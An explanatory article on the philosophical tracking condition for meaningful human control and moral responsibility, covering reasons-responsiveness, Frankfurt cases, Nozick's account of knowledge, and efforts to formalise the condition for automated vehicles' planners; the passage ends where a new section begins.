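# The tracking condition for moral responsibility and its formalisation in automated vehicles

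## Moral responsibility, control and automated vehicles

The tracking condition requires the behaviour of a machine that acts for people to vary with the human reasons and the facts that matter in a situation, so that different reasons or facts would have led to suitably different behaviour. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed it as one of two conditions that must hold for people to keep the kind of control that leaves them responsible for what the machine does. The other, the tracing condition, concerns what the people who design and use the machine understand about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worked at Delft University of Technology, where much of the later work on expressing the tracking condition mathematically was also done.

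The tracking condition requires an automated vehicle to respond to the relevant human reasons. Because the vehicle's software typically picks a path by comparing numbers, engineers who want it to meet the condition have to write those reasons as functions of things it can measure, such as its distance from a cyclist or the seconds it has spent behind one. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue that the condition also needs formalising because, without some method of evaluation, nobody can tell whether a vehicle's behaviour fits the reasons. They suggest that a regulator could use such a method when approving a new vehicle, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. Whether the functions capture what the philosophers meant by tracking is a separate and harder question.

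### Moral responsibility and its conditions

Someone is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Legal responsibility overlaps with moral responsibility but has different rules. Under strict liability, a company may owe compensation for a harm even if it did nothing wrong, whereas criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

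Philosophers commonly name two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the action was up to the person in the right way. A driver who swerves during a first, unforeseeable seizure does not meet it. The knowledge condition requires some awareness of what one is doing, what it will lead to, why it matters morally and what else one could do. A driver who sets off without knowing that someone has tampered with the brakes does not meet this condition. Some philosophers treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition, and the two are hard to separate when a machine is involved, because a person who cannot tell what the machine will do has less control over it.

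Philosophers disagree about what sort of control moral responsibility requires. Every human action has causes, and many of them, such as genes, upbringing and circumstance, are outside the person's control. Incompatibilists think responsibility would require a power to act free of such influence. Libertarians, in the philosophical sense, believe humans have this power, while free will sceptics believe that nobody has it and that nobody is ever truly responsible. Compatibilists deny that responsibility requires this power. They think a person can be responsible for an action that has a complete causal explanation, provided the causes are of the right kind.

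Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought people were morally responsible for actions that came from their own desires or character and not from coercion. This criterion is too broad, because the actions of someone with a severe mental disorder may also come from their desires. Present-day compatibilists instead look for a capacity for rational control. The tracking condition derives from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control, in which control depends on whether the process behind an action can respond to reasons.

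Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt compatibilism because it allows for their project, without taking a side in the general debate about free will. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans possess, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility for it, and if sceptics about free will are right, there was never any responsibility to preserve. A libertarian could answer that a person who freely decides to deploy a machine stays responsible for that decision, which makes the argument less decisive. Compatibilism still has an advantage for engineers because it directs attention to how a process works, which they can examine and change.

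### The responsibility gap and meaningful human control

Machines that learn can make both conditions harder to meet. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be blamed for a machine's behaviour only if they could to some extent predict and control it. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee. If it then causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, there is a responsibility gap. In 2016, a car driving in autonomous mode crashed after its software misclassified a large white truck ahead as a piece of sky, and the driver died. One might blame the driver for trusting the system or the company for selling it, but whether either deserves blame depends on what they could have known and done.

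Daniel Tigard, among others, has denied that artificial intelligence opens a gap of this kind. In 2021, Santoni de Sio and his colleague Giulio Mecacci defended the worry but distinguished four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody able to explain the machine's behaviour to those it affects, no public official able to account for it, or nobody who takes on the duty of preventing harm. The last gap is important for design because it can exist long before any accident.

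The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Critics feared that such weapons would lead to more wrongs in war and that nobody would answer for the resulting crimes. They also held that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine is wrong in itself. The campaigning organisation Article 36 proposed the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars welcomed the principle, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. Having a human present is not enough, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two analysts of military technology, illustrated with an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes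 on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing to provide a detailed account. At the end of their paper, they applied both to self-driving cars, arguing that traffic accidents threaten people's lives and physical safety as much as military operations do.

### How an automated vehicle drives

Many automated vehicles divide driving among separate components. Sensing includes the cameras and other instruments, and the software that locates the vehicle and detects what surrounds it. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner sets the path and speed the vehicle will follow, and motion control converts these into steering, acceleration and braking.

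The planner is the component on which most of the work on tracking concentrates. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, describe one that they ran in simulation. It joins short, precomputed stretches of motion into possible paths and searches for the path with the lowest cost, where the cost is

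$$J_{\text{path}} = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{clearance}} + w_4 J_{\text{rule}}$$

The four terms penalise a path for being long, being jerky, running close to obstacles and entering an area that traffic rules forbid. The weights *w* set how much each penalty counts. A controller then follows the chosen path by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step, within limits on acceleration and steering angle.

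In normal circumstances, the researchers give the rule term a large weight, so the planner treats the wrong side of a solid line much like an obstacle. This affects tracking because, if the weight is large enough, the planner never chooses a path across the line while a lawful path remains, however long the vehicle has waited. The formula includes the lawmaker's reason and, through clearance, part of the cyclist's. But none of the four terms counts waiting time, so the driver's impatience cannot directly change the result.

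Other systems use a single neural network, rather than separate components, to map sensor data directly to driving actions. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems have no intermediate stage at which an engineer could compare possible paths with human reasons. The engineer therefore has to test tracking from the outside, by changing the situation and observing whether the decision changes.

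Vehicles also differ in how much they leave to a human. A widely used scale from the engineering body SAE International runs from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the human counts as the driver and must supervise constantly, even while software steers and brakes. At level 3, the human may stop supervising but must take over when the system signals them to. Systems at these intermediate levels count as partial automation. At level 4, the vehicle needs no human backup within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic its engineers designed it for. Level 5, full automation in the strict sense, would have no such limits.

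Each arrangement can create a responsibility gap. A supervising driver is easy to identify after a crash, but people lose attention when they watch passively for a long time, so blame may fall on someone who had little real chance to intervene. A driverless taxi has no supervising driver, so any responsibility must lie with designers, operators or regulators. The choice of domain also affects control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could arguably still be under meaningful human control if road builders gave it its own lanes, because it would then not encounter the situations it cannot handle.

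Driverless vehicles are already in ordinary commercial use. Waymo had robotaxis in 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), with a further expansion in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Supervised driving also continues. For instance, Waymo planned tests in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*).

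### A Tesla behind a cyclist

Several of the formal studies start from the same event, which the Delft researchers took from a YouTube video. A Tesla is running Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of the company's driving software that required human supervision. It is behind a slow cyclist on a fairly narrow two-way road, where double solid yellow lines forbid overtaking. Although the opposite lane is empty, the Tesla stays behind the cyclist until a human overtakes.

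The published accounts differ on which human driver overtakes. In the introduction to *Assessing the Alignment*, Suryana and colleagues write that a human driver intervenes after a few seconds and overtakes, which seems to mean that the person in the Tesla takes the wheel. Later in the same paper, a driver ahead of the Tesla overtakes illegally. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues describe the car following for an extended period and write only that human drivers in similar situations may choose to overtake. The difference hardly affects the mathematics, but it matters for responsibility because in the first version a supervisor corrected the machine, while in the second another driver broke the law and the Tesla's driver did nothing.

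The conflict of reasons is the same in every version. The lawmaker drew the double line for everyone's safety and wants vehicles to keep to their side of it. The driver wants to lose no time. The cyclist wants to ride safely and in comfort. Passing too close is dangerous, but experiments have found that cyclists also feel at risk when a vehicle follows them for around 20 seconds. A wide overtake across the line would therefore suit the driver and probably the cyclist, but it would break the law. Squeezing past within the lane would be legal on the double-line rule and save time, but it would frighten the cyclist. Following keeps the car legal, but it delays the driver and leaves the cyclist with a car close behind.

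Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed the scene to 18 experts on automated vehicles. To sharpen the conflict, they added a passenger on the way to an important meeting, who was not part of the original event. Some experts predicted that the car would stay behind because its makers had programmed it to obey traffic law; others expected the driver to lose patience and take over. Several volunteered that the car *should* overtake despite the line. Only one, the only expert with a background in the legal side of automated driving, said that it should stay behind. Because the interviewers had asked what would happen next, these opinions don't show how many of the experts favoured each action. Experts cited safety both for staying behind, which avoids a risky manoeuvre, and for overtaking,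 since a car that holds up traffic may create other risks.

Suryana and colleagues treat the Tesla's behaviour as a misalignment with human judgement, but the founding paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gives some support to the opposite view. They wrote that an automated driving system must be able to comply always with all the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not with an individual driver's own reading of them. By that standard, a car that waits behind a solid line is responding to the relevant reason. Someone who favours overtaking has to argue that the purpose of the line no longer applies when the road is empty, or that the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's delay together outweigh it. The tracking condition does not settle whether the Tesla failed to track human reasons, because it leaves open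 whose reasons are relevant.

The footage could not show whether the car was tracking the reasons, even if everyone agreed on what they were. Tracking depends on what the car would have done if the line had been broken, a lorry had been approaching, or the cyclist had waved it past. Software that stays behind anything in front of it, for no reason connected with the law or the cyclist, could have produced the same video.

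## Reasons-responsiveness in a single person

The question of what the Tesla would have done in other circumstances is based on a test that Fischer and Ravizza designed for people. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argued that responsibility requires guidance control. A person has guidance control of an action when the mechanism that produces it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean the process that actually leads to the action, such as deliberation, habit or compulsion.

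### Frankfurt cases

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the intuitive principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. He used a kind of example now called a Frankfurt case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. A benevolent demon, Jerry Garcia, also wants him to play, and watches for any sign that he is about to stop so that he can manipulate him into carrying on. The sign never comes, so Garcia does nothing. Zappa could not have avoided playing, but he seems just as responsible for it as if Garcia had not been there.

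Fischer uses the term "regulative control" for control that includes real access to alternatives. Zappa lacks it but still has guidance control. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (1999) explains the difference by saying that people can control their behaviour without having control *over* it.

Some incompatibilists object to the example by asking whether the sign guarantees what Zappa will decide. If it does, earlier causes already settle his decisions, and an incompatibilist will deny that he was responsible. If it doesn't, he could still decide at the last moment to stop. Others point out that Zappa keeps a small alternative, since he could have shown the sign. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, answers this second objection. He argues that if a person were not responsible because they had no alternatives, adding the bare possibility of an involuntary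 blush that would have alerted a demon could hardly make them responsible. Fischer admits that this is an appeal to intuition and does not settle the matter.

Frankfurt cases also challenge the view that responsibility depends on responsiveness to reasons. Suppose Jimi Hendrix had walked into the studio and asked Zappa to play the electric guitar instead. Zappa would normally have been glad to, but with Garcia watching, he would have kept playing the banjo. He therefore seems unresponsive to a good reason. Fischer's solution was to ask whether the mechanism that produced the action, rather than the person, responds to reasons. Zappa's ordinary deliberation produced the playing, and Garcia contributed nothing. If we hold that deliberation fixed and remove Garcia, Zappa would pick up the guitar when Hendrix asked.

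The imagined situation reveals a disposition of the process that actually operated. A glass on a shelf is likewise fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Fischer can therefore say that responsibility depends only on what actually happens, while still using possible situations to describe it.

### Three strengths of responsiveness

Responding to reasons involves two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action, and reactivity is the capacity to choose and act in line with them. A person can be receptive to a reason without reacting to it. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) gives the example of Thomas, who has promised to collect a friend from the airport. He knows that he ought to go, but he stays at home because one of his favourite films is on television.

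Fischer and Ravizza compare three strengths of responsiveness. Each concerns possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person has sufficient reason to act differently than they actually did.

| Strength | The person recognises the sufficient reason | The person acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | in the closest such situation | in the closest such situation |
| Weak | in at least one such situation, however remote | in that same situation |
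| Moderate | across many such situations, in an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons | in at least one such situation |

Strong responsiveness asks too much, as Thomas's case shows. His promise already gave him sufficient reason to leave the house, and no situation is closer to the actual one than the actual one itself. His deliberation is therefore not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, Thomas would not be responsible for leaving his friend stranded, and neither would anyone else who knowingly ignores a decisive reason. (The appeal to close situations resembles Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, a parallel that Fischer, in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, draws himself.)

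Weak responsiveness is too easy to satisfy. Coates and Swenson adapt an example from Fischer and Ravizza in which Eric is thinking of buying a Super Bowl ticket. He sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy, but not a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. If he would refrain at exactly $1,000, he meets the weak condition, although he plainly doesn't understand why the price matters. Responding in more situations doesn't help if the reasons are just as senseless. McKenna (2005), in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions*, imagines a woman who would refuse to help an injured man only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

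Fischer and Ravizza's answer is moderate responsiveness. To judge whether someone's recognition of reasons forms an understandable pattern, they imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer who knows the person's values and beliefs and asks what the person would count as a reason in various circumstances. Eric would fail the interview, but a person of modest means who found $1,000 and every higher price too expensive would pass.

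In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza defend a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them. This fits much of ordinary practice. People excuse young children partly because children cannot see the force of many reasons, but they commonly blame someone who sees a good reason and ignores it.

Even the stricter requirement may be too weak. A person could recognise reasons in a sensible pattern overall but be unable to recognise the one reason that counted against what they did. They would still meet the requirement, although blaming them seems unfair. Patrick Todd and Neal Tognazzini, among others, have therefore argued for a stronger standard of receptivity.

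### Making a mechanism one's own

If a neurosurgeon secretly rewired how a person deliberates, the new process might respond very well to reasons, yet many people would hesitate to hold the patient responsible for the first action it led to. In the chapter *Taking Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a history in which the person has made the mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it.

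To take responsibility, a person must see that their choices and actions have effects in the world, and accept that they are a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude because of how they act. This view of themselves must also be appropriately based on the evidence. Children normally come to see themselves this way during their moral education. They take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, so as adults they do not have to repeat the process before each action.

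A sailor who knows that his rudder is broken fails the first element, since he no longer thinks that his choices affect where the boat goes. The second element is more controversial. The philosopher Alfred Mele described Phil, who has become convinced that nobody is ever truly responsible. Phil still cares about other people and behaves much as before, but he no longer sees himself as a fair target for resentment, so by Fischer and Ravizza's standard he is not responsible for what he does. This result is odd, because it lets a person escape responsibility by being persuaded of a philosophical thesis. Fischer and Ravizza accepted it in *Replies* (2000), arguing that Phil lacks the engagement with his own actions that reactions such as resentment respond to. Six years later Fischer was willing to consider dropping the second element and keeping the other two.

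The philosopher Michael Bratman questioned whether history matters. If the neurosurgeon's patient now has a stable set of desires that respond strongly to reasons, the surgeon may have done wrong and still have produced a responsible person. Fischer and Ravizza reply with the example of two drunk people who are equally incapable of responding to reasons, one because he chose to drink and the other because someone spiked his glass. Only the first is responsible for what he then does, although they differ only in their histories. Fischer and Ravizza call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier time when the person was still responsive. They concede that the example does not show that history matters when the person *is* responsive, which is the case Bratman raised, but they think it would be strange if history mattered in one case and not in the other.

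The ownership condition must also cover more thorough kinds of manipulation. According to Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds that a man under direct, moment-by-moment manipulation is not responsible, because the mechanism is not his own, but that he can be responsible if the manipulators only set up his life at the beginning and then left him alone. Incompatibilists see no principled difference between the two cases, since in both someone else has arranged for him to act as he does.

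### The agoraphobic and the burning house

Mele's best-known objection concerns reactivity. Fred is so afraid of leaving home that he has not gone out for ten years, despite incentives from his family, and he misses his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire, and if the house had been ablaze that day he would have left it and gone on to the wedding. So there is one possible situation in which he acts on a sufficient reason to go out. Assuming that he also recognises reasons in a normal way, his deliberation counts as moderately responsive and he is responsible for missing the wedding. Mele thinks this is the wrong result, given that Fred is not responsible for having the phobia.

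Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible but deny that he is to blame. In their sense, a responsible person is someone to whom praise, blame and similar reactions could in principle apply, whether or not he deserves any of them. They want to distinguish Fred from a person with a truly irresistible urge and from a person whose brain someone else is stimulating. The difference is real, but drawing it this way leaves a thin notion of responsibility, because Fred can be fully responsible for missing the wedding even when nobody has grounds to hold it against him. Such a notion would do little to address a responsibility gap.

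The reply also has to explain why Fred's flight from a fire, which shows that he can respond to a fire, should show that he could have responded to his daughter's invitation to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza answer that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. In a later reply to Pereboom, Fischer writes that the mechanism must be "keyed to" the incentive that the person actually faces, even if determinism means that the person could not have acted on it.

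Ten years of failed incentives are some evidence against this claim in Fred's case. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) attacks it more generally, arguing that psychopathy points to at least two separate systems for recognising reasons, and that reactivity divides in a similar way. If that is right, a person might react readily to threats to their own interests and hardly at all to moral reasons, so their reaction to threats would be little evidence of how they react to moral reasons.

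Fischer eventually said he could accept a stricter condition. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which reacting only in the outer spheres would not be enough for responsibility. He kept the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, adding that someone who can react to any reason may still find it very hard to do so in a particular context. He did not say where the boundary between the spheres should lie.

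McKenna proposes instead that a person should react to sufficient reasons in more than one possible situation, though the pattern of reaction need not be as broad as the pattern of recognition. Mele pointed out to him that it is difficult to say how broad it must be. McKenna suggests making the condition strong enough to handle the counterexamples. This would exclude Fred, but it gives no independent reason for choosing one strength over another. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility needs much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza require.

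### Mechanisms, agents and actual causes

All of these conditions hold the mechanism fixed while the reasons change, so how responsive a person seems depends heavily on how one describes the mechanism. In another of Coates and Swenson's examples, Marcia has also promised to collect a friend from the airport, but she is depressed and cannot get herself off the couch. Coates and Swenson take the mechanism to be her *depressed* practical reasoning, so only situations in which she is depressed are relevant. In those, she might leave the flat only for a million dollars or to escape a fire. If one describes the mechanism simply as practical reasoning, situations in which she feels well become relevant too, and she looks as responsive as anyone else.

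A description of the mechanism can also be too narrow. If it includes every detail of the person's brain and surroundings, it leaves nothing to vary. Fred's case also depends on how the mechanism is described. Perhaps a fire would replace his anxious deliberation with panicked flight, which is arguably a different mechanism. His escape would then not be evidence that the original mechanism was even weakly reactive.

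Fischer and Ravizza mostly rely on intuition to decide when two situations involve the same mechanism. McKenna has looked for a standard in how morally competent people interpret actions as showing good or ill will towards others. This may work for humans, whose motives other people are used to interpreting, but it is much less clear how it would apply to software.

One way to avoid the problem is to say that people, rather than mechanisms, respond to reasons. McKenna moved to a theory of this kind in 2013. Responsiveness is most naturally a property of people, but such a theory has to explain how Zappa can be responsive when Garcia would keep him playing the banjo whatever Hendrix asked. A possible answer is that Garcia's presence masks an ability that Zappa still has, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile.

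Carolina Sartorio explains sensitivity to reasons through the actual causes of an action, without appealing to mechanisms or possible situations. In a review of her book *Causation and Free Will*, Franklin (2016) illustrates her view with a man who shoots someone named Furt but would not have done so if Furt had had five children. Sartorio concludes that the absence of this reason not to shoot was one of the actual causes of the shooting. She holds that a person is sensitive to reasons when a wide enough range of such absences helps to cause the action, perhaps along with reasons in its favour. A compulsive action may come from the same positive reasons as a free one, but far fewer absences help to cause it.

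This gives a literal sense to the idea that only the actual course of events matters, but it relies on a contentious theory of causation. Moya Espí, in *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals*, doubts that absences can be causes. Franklin objects that Sartorio infers "the absence was a cause" from "he would have refrained" without explaining when such an inference is valid. Franklin also argues that the account conflicts with Frankfurt cases. Sartorio thinks that switching a train to another track does not cause its arrival at a station if both tracks lead there. Similarly, the person's own reasons would seem not to cause the action in a Frankfurt case, since the demon guarantees the outcome. Sartorio's reply depends on denying that causes of causes are always causes of the final effect, and Franklin is not persuaded by it.

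Sartorio's evidence that the absence of a reason was a cause is that the person would have acted differently if the reason had been present. Measuring responsiveness under her theory therefore still requires considering, or creating, the situation in which the reason is present.

### Degrees of responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold, although they allow blame to vary. Coates and Swenson argue that responsibility itself comes in degrees. They measure reactivity by how close the actual situation is to the nearest one in which the same mechanism acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Thomas would have gone to the airport if he had felt slightly less lazy or the television schedule had been different. Marcia would have acted differently only if there had been a fire or if a fortune had been at stake. On this measure, Thomas is more responsible than Marcia,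 though both pass the threshold.

Closeness here is similarity between whole situations, and Coates and Swenson do not think one can calculate it by counting differences. An extra blade of grass on a lawn makes almost no difference, while a brief suspension of gravity that saves a falling climber makes a very large one, however much else stays the same. Only the process that actually leads to the action matters, so two murderers who act from identical motives are equally to blame even if a demon stands ready to intervene with one of them.

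Receptivity also varies in the range of reasons a person can recognise and in how intelligible the pattern of recognition is. Coates and Swenson compare a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old who have each robbed a shop. Either would have stopped on noticing a security camera, so they are about equally reactive in this respect. But the teenager is less able to appreciate moral reasons, which makes her less responsible.

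Bigots are an awkward case for this view because they may fail to see any reason to treat others as equals, yet many people would blame them more for that. Coates and Swenson answer that current receptivity to reasons only partly determines how responsible someone is. Experiments in social psychology raise a wider doubt. They suggest that incidental features of a situation, which give no reason to act, influence behaviour more than people suppose. On a graded theory, this influence can lower responsibility to some extent, whereas defenders of a single threshold have to decide whether ordinary people reach it.

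The graded view also handles Fred's case better. He is responsible to a very small degree, because the nearest situation in which he goes out is so remote. Fischer and Ravizza had suggested something similar when they wrote that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help in working out a theory of blameworthiness.

### Choices for a formal model

A mathematical version of responsiveness has to specify what stays fixed when the reasons change, rather than leave this to intuition. For the simulated planner described earlier, this could be the planner with its cost weights, the entire vehicle, or the vehicle together with a supervising driver. If the engineers adjust the weights between situations, they are no longer testing the same mechanism. If a supervising driver takes over behind the cyclist, the planner alone may be unresponsive even though the vehicle and driver together respond.

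The model also needs a variation set, the range of altered situations in which to examine the behaviour. Its builders could look for the nearest situation in which the vehicle behaves differently, as Coates and Swenson would, or examine a broad range, as Fischer and Ravizza do for receptivity. The first option requires a measure of distance, and someone must decide whether removing a painted line is a larger change than adding a lorry. With the second, a high share of situations in which the vehicle does the right thing can conceal a senseless pattern. Like Eric with ticket prices, a vehicle might overtake when an oncoming lorry is 200 metres away, refuse at 250 metres and overtake again at 300.

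An engineer who wants to know what to repair needs to test recognition and action separately. The car that mistook a white truck for the sky failed at something like receptivity. A planner that receives an accurate count of the seconds spent behind a cyclist, but has no term for them in its cost formula, fails at something like reactivity. The same planner would still swerve around an obstacle, so software can react to one reason but not another, and each reason needs its own test.

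Philosophers can stipulate that a person has "sufficient reason to do otherwise", but anyone modelling the Tesla has to decide whether 20 seconds behind a cyclist is enough to justify crossing a double line, and there may be no single correct answer. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that reasons do not always favour one course of action over the rest and that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. A model could allow for this by accepting several actions as adequate responses, whereas one that ranks every action on a single scale assumes that the reasons are comparable.

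A formal test of reasons-responsiveness can produce a verdict or a score. A verdict needs a threshold, which Fischer and McKenna left open. A score needs no threshold until a regulator has to approve or reject a vehicle. Neither would cover the ownership part of guidance control, because a vehicle's planning software does not see itself as a fair target for resentment and cannot take responsibility for how it works. Ownership has to come from the people who design and use the vehicle.

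## The tracking condition for people acting through machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both parts of guidance control to machines. Responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition, and the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own became the tracing condition. They took the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain the difference between knowing something and happening to be right about it.

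### Nozick's account of knowledge

On the traditional view, people know something if they believe it, it is true and they have good grounds for believing it. In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that someone can meet all three conditions by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a viewer who is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to the kitchen. Rain interrupts the match, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he is this year's champion and switches off. The real match then resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and based on good grounds, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

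Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, replaced the need for good grounds with two conditions about what the person would believe in other situations. On his account, a person S knows that p if:

1. p is true
2. S believes that p
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

In *Nozick's defense of closure*, Baumann calls condition 3 the variation condition and condition 4 the adherence condition. The tennis viewer fails the variation condition, because if Federer had lost after the rain, the viewer would still have believed that Federer had won.

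The adherence condition requires more than that p is true and S believes it. S must also believe p in nearby situations where p is true and something else is slightly different. Nozick borrows an example from Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it. All the country's media then falsely deny the story, and everyone who hears the denial believes it or no longer knows what to think. One man happens to miss the denial and still believes that the dictator is dead. He does not know this, because he could easily have heard the denial, and then he would have lost his belief. Nozick says that a belief tracks the truth when it meets both conditions.

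Only situations close to the actual one count. A traveller who sees a barn does not know that it is a barn if the region is full of papier-mâché imitations that would have fooled them. Imitations in another country do not affect whether the traveller knows.

Nozick also had to take account of how people form their beliefs. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe that he was well. Yet she surely knows that he is well when he is standing in front of her. Nozick therefore held fixed the method she actually used, which was to look at him. If the grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would not believe that he was well. This resembles Fischer and Ravizza's decision to hold the mechanism fixed, and it has the same weakness. Baumann reports that nobody has found a principled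 way to say which method a person is using, so Nozick's defenders and critics can each choose the description that suits them.

### The closure objection

Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* presents thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory, but most of the debate has concerned a consequence that Nozick pointed out himself. When he is sitting in a chair in Jerusalem, his belief that he is sitting there tracks the truth, because if he were standing up or in a neighbouring town, he would notice. His sitting in Jerusalem entails that he is not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe he is in Jerusalem. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe that he wasn't. On his theory, he therefore knows that he is in Jerusalem and that this entails he is not in the tank, but he does not know that he is not in the tank.

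Most philosophers accept some version of closure, the principle that people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly says it is widely regarded as the default position. Without it, a person could truthfully say that she knows she has hands but does not know that she is not a handless brain in a vat. Baumann writes that if any objection to Nozick's account is "the killer objection", it is that Nozick denies closure. Baumann defends Nozick by pointing to a more limited principle in Nozick's text, on which an inference gives knowledge only if the belief in the premise also tracks the truth of the conclusion.

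The objection does little damage to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's use of the theory, because they need only the idea of one thing varying with another and do not claim that a machine knows anything. There is nothing strange about an instrument that tracks one fact without tracking everything that the fact entails. Baumann mentions a thermometer that is reliable only between 0°C and 100°C. Its reading of 37°C tracks the temperature, but the thermometer does not track the entailed fact that the temperature is not below −40°C, because it is not reliable at −40°C. This would sound absurd only as a claim about knowledge, that someone could know it is 37°C without knowing that it is not below −40°C.

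Because closure fails, engineers cannot infer that a vehicle tracks one fact from its success in tracking another. A car might reliably detect whether the opposite lane is clear, yet be unable to detect that its camera has frozen on an old picture of a clear lane.

Nozick extended tracking from belief to action later in the same book. According to the course notes *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), he found that closure fails for action too, but that the failure played no deep role in the problem of free will.

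### The argument from people to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is morally responsible for an action only if the mechanism leading to it responds to reasons.
2. When a person acts through an autonomous machine, the machine is part of that mechanism.
3. Therefore, a person is morally responsible for what they do through the machine only if the whole mechanism, including the machine, responds to reasons.

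The first premise comes from Fischer and Ravizza, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make it stricter. In their summary, the person must be able to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's moderate responsiveness requires action in only one possible situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also treat phobias as an excuse, as with an agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and rescue someone but finds it extremely difficult. Fischer and Ravizza held that Fred, the agoraphobic who missed his daughter's wedding, was responsible though not to blame. Their arguments do not by themselves support the stricter version, though it makes sense for machines, since a car that would brake for pedestrians in only one possible situation is not under anyone's control.

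Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support the second premise with the view that the human mind is "extended, embedded, and embodied", so that decisions depend on more than the brain. On this view, a notebook can be part of how someone remembers, and a targeting computer might be part of how a commander decides. The view is controversial, and a weapon that selects its own targets is more like a subordinate than a notebook. People often act through subordinates, but nobody thinks a subordinate's deliberation becomes part of the superior's mind.

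The premise doesn't need such a strong view of the mind, because Fischer and Ravizza's "mechanism" is just the process that actually leads to the action. If a commander releases a weapon and the weapon then picks a target, both steps belong to that process. But this weaker reading makes the first premise harder to defend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the outcome and cannot blame the coin. Yet the coin would have landed the same way whatever the reasons for either option, so the process that selected the outcome did not respond to those reasons. The person is responsible because their earlier decision to leave the matter to chance did respond to reasons.

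So there seem to be two ways to be responsible for an outcome, by controlling it or by knowingly taking a risk with it. The argument is convincing for control, but it does not show that people escape responsibility whenever the machine they used was unresponsive.

A second difficulty is that Fischer and Ravizza described one person's mechanism. Legislators, engineers, mechanics and a driver may all contribute to what an automated car does, and the combined process is not obviously any one person's mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and allow the machine to respond to the reasons of any relevant human involved. They use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

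### Varying with someone else's reasons

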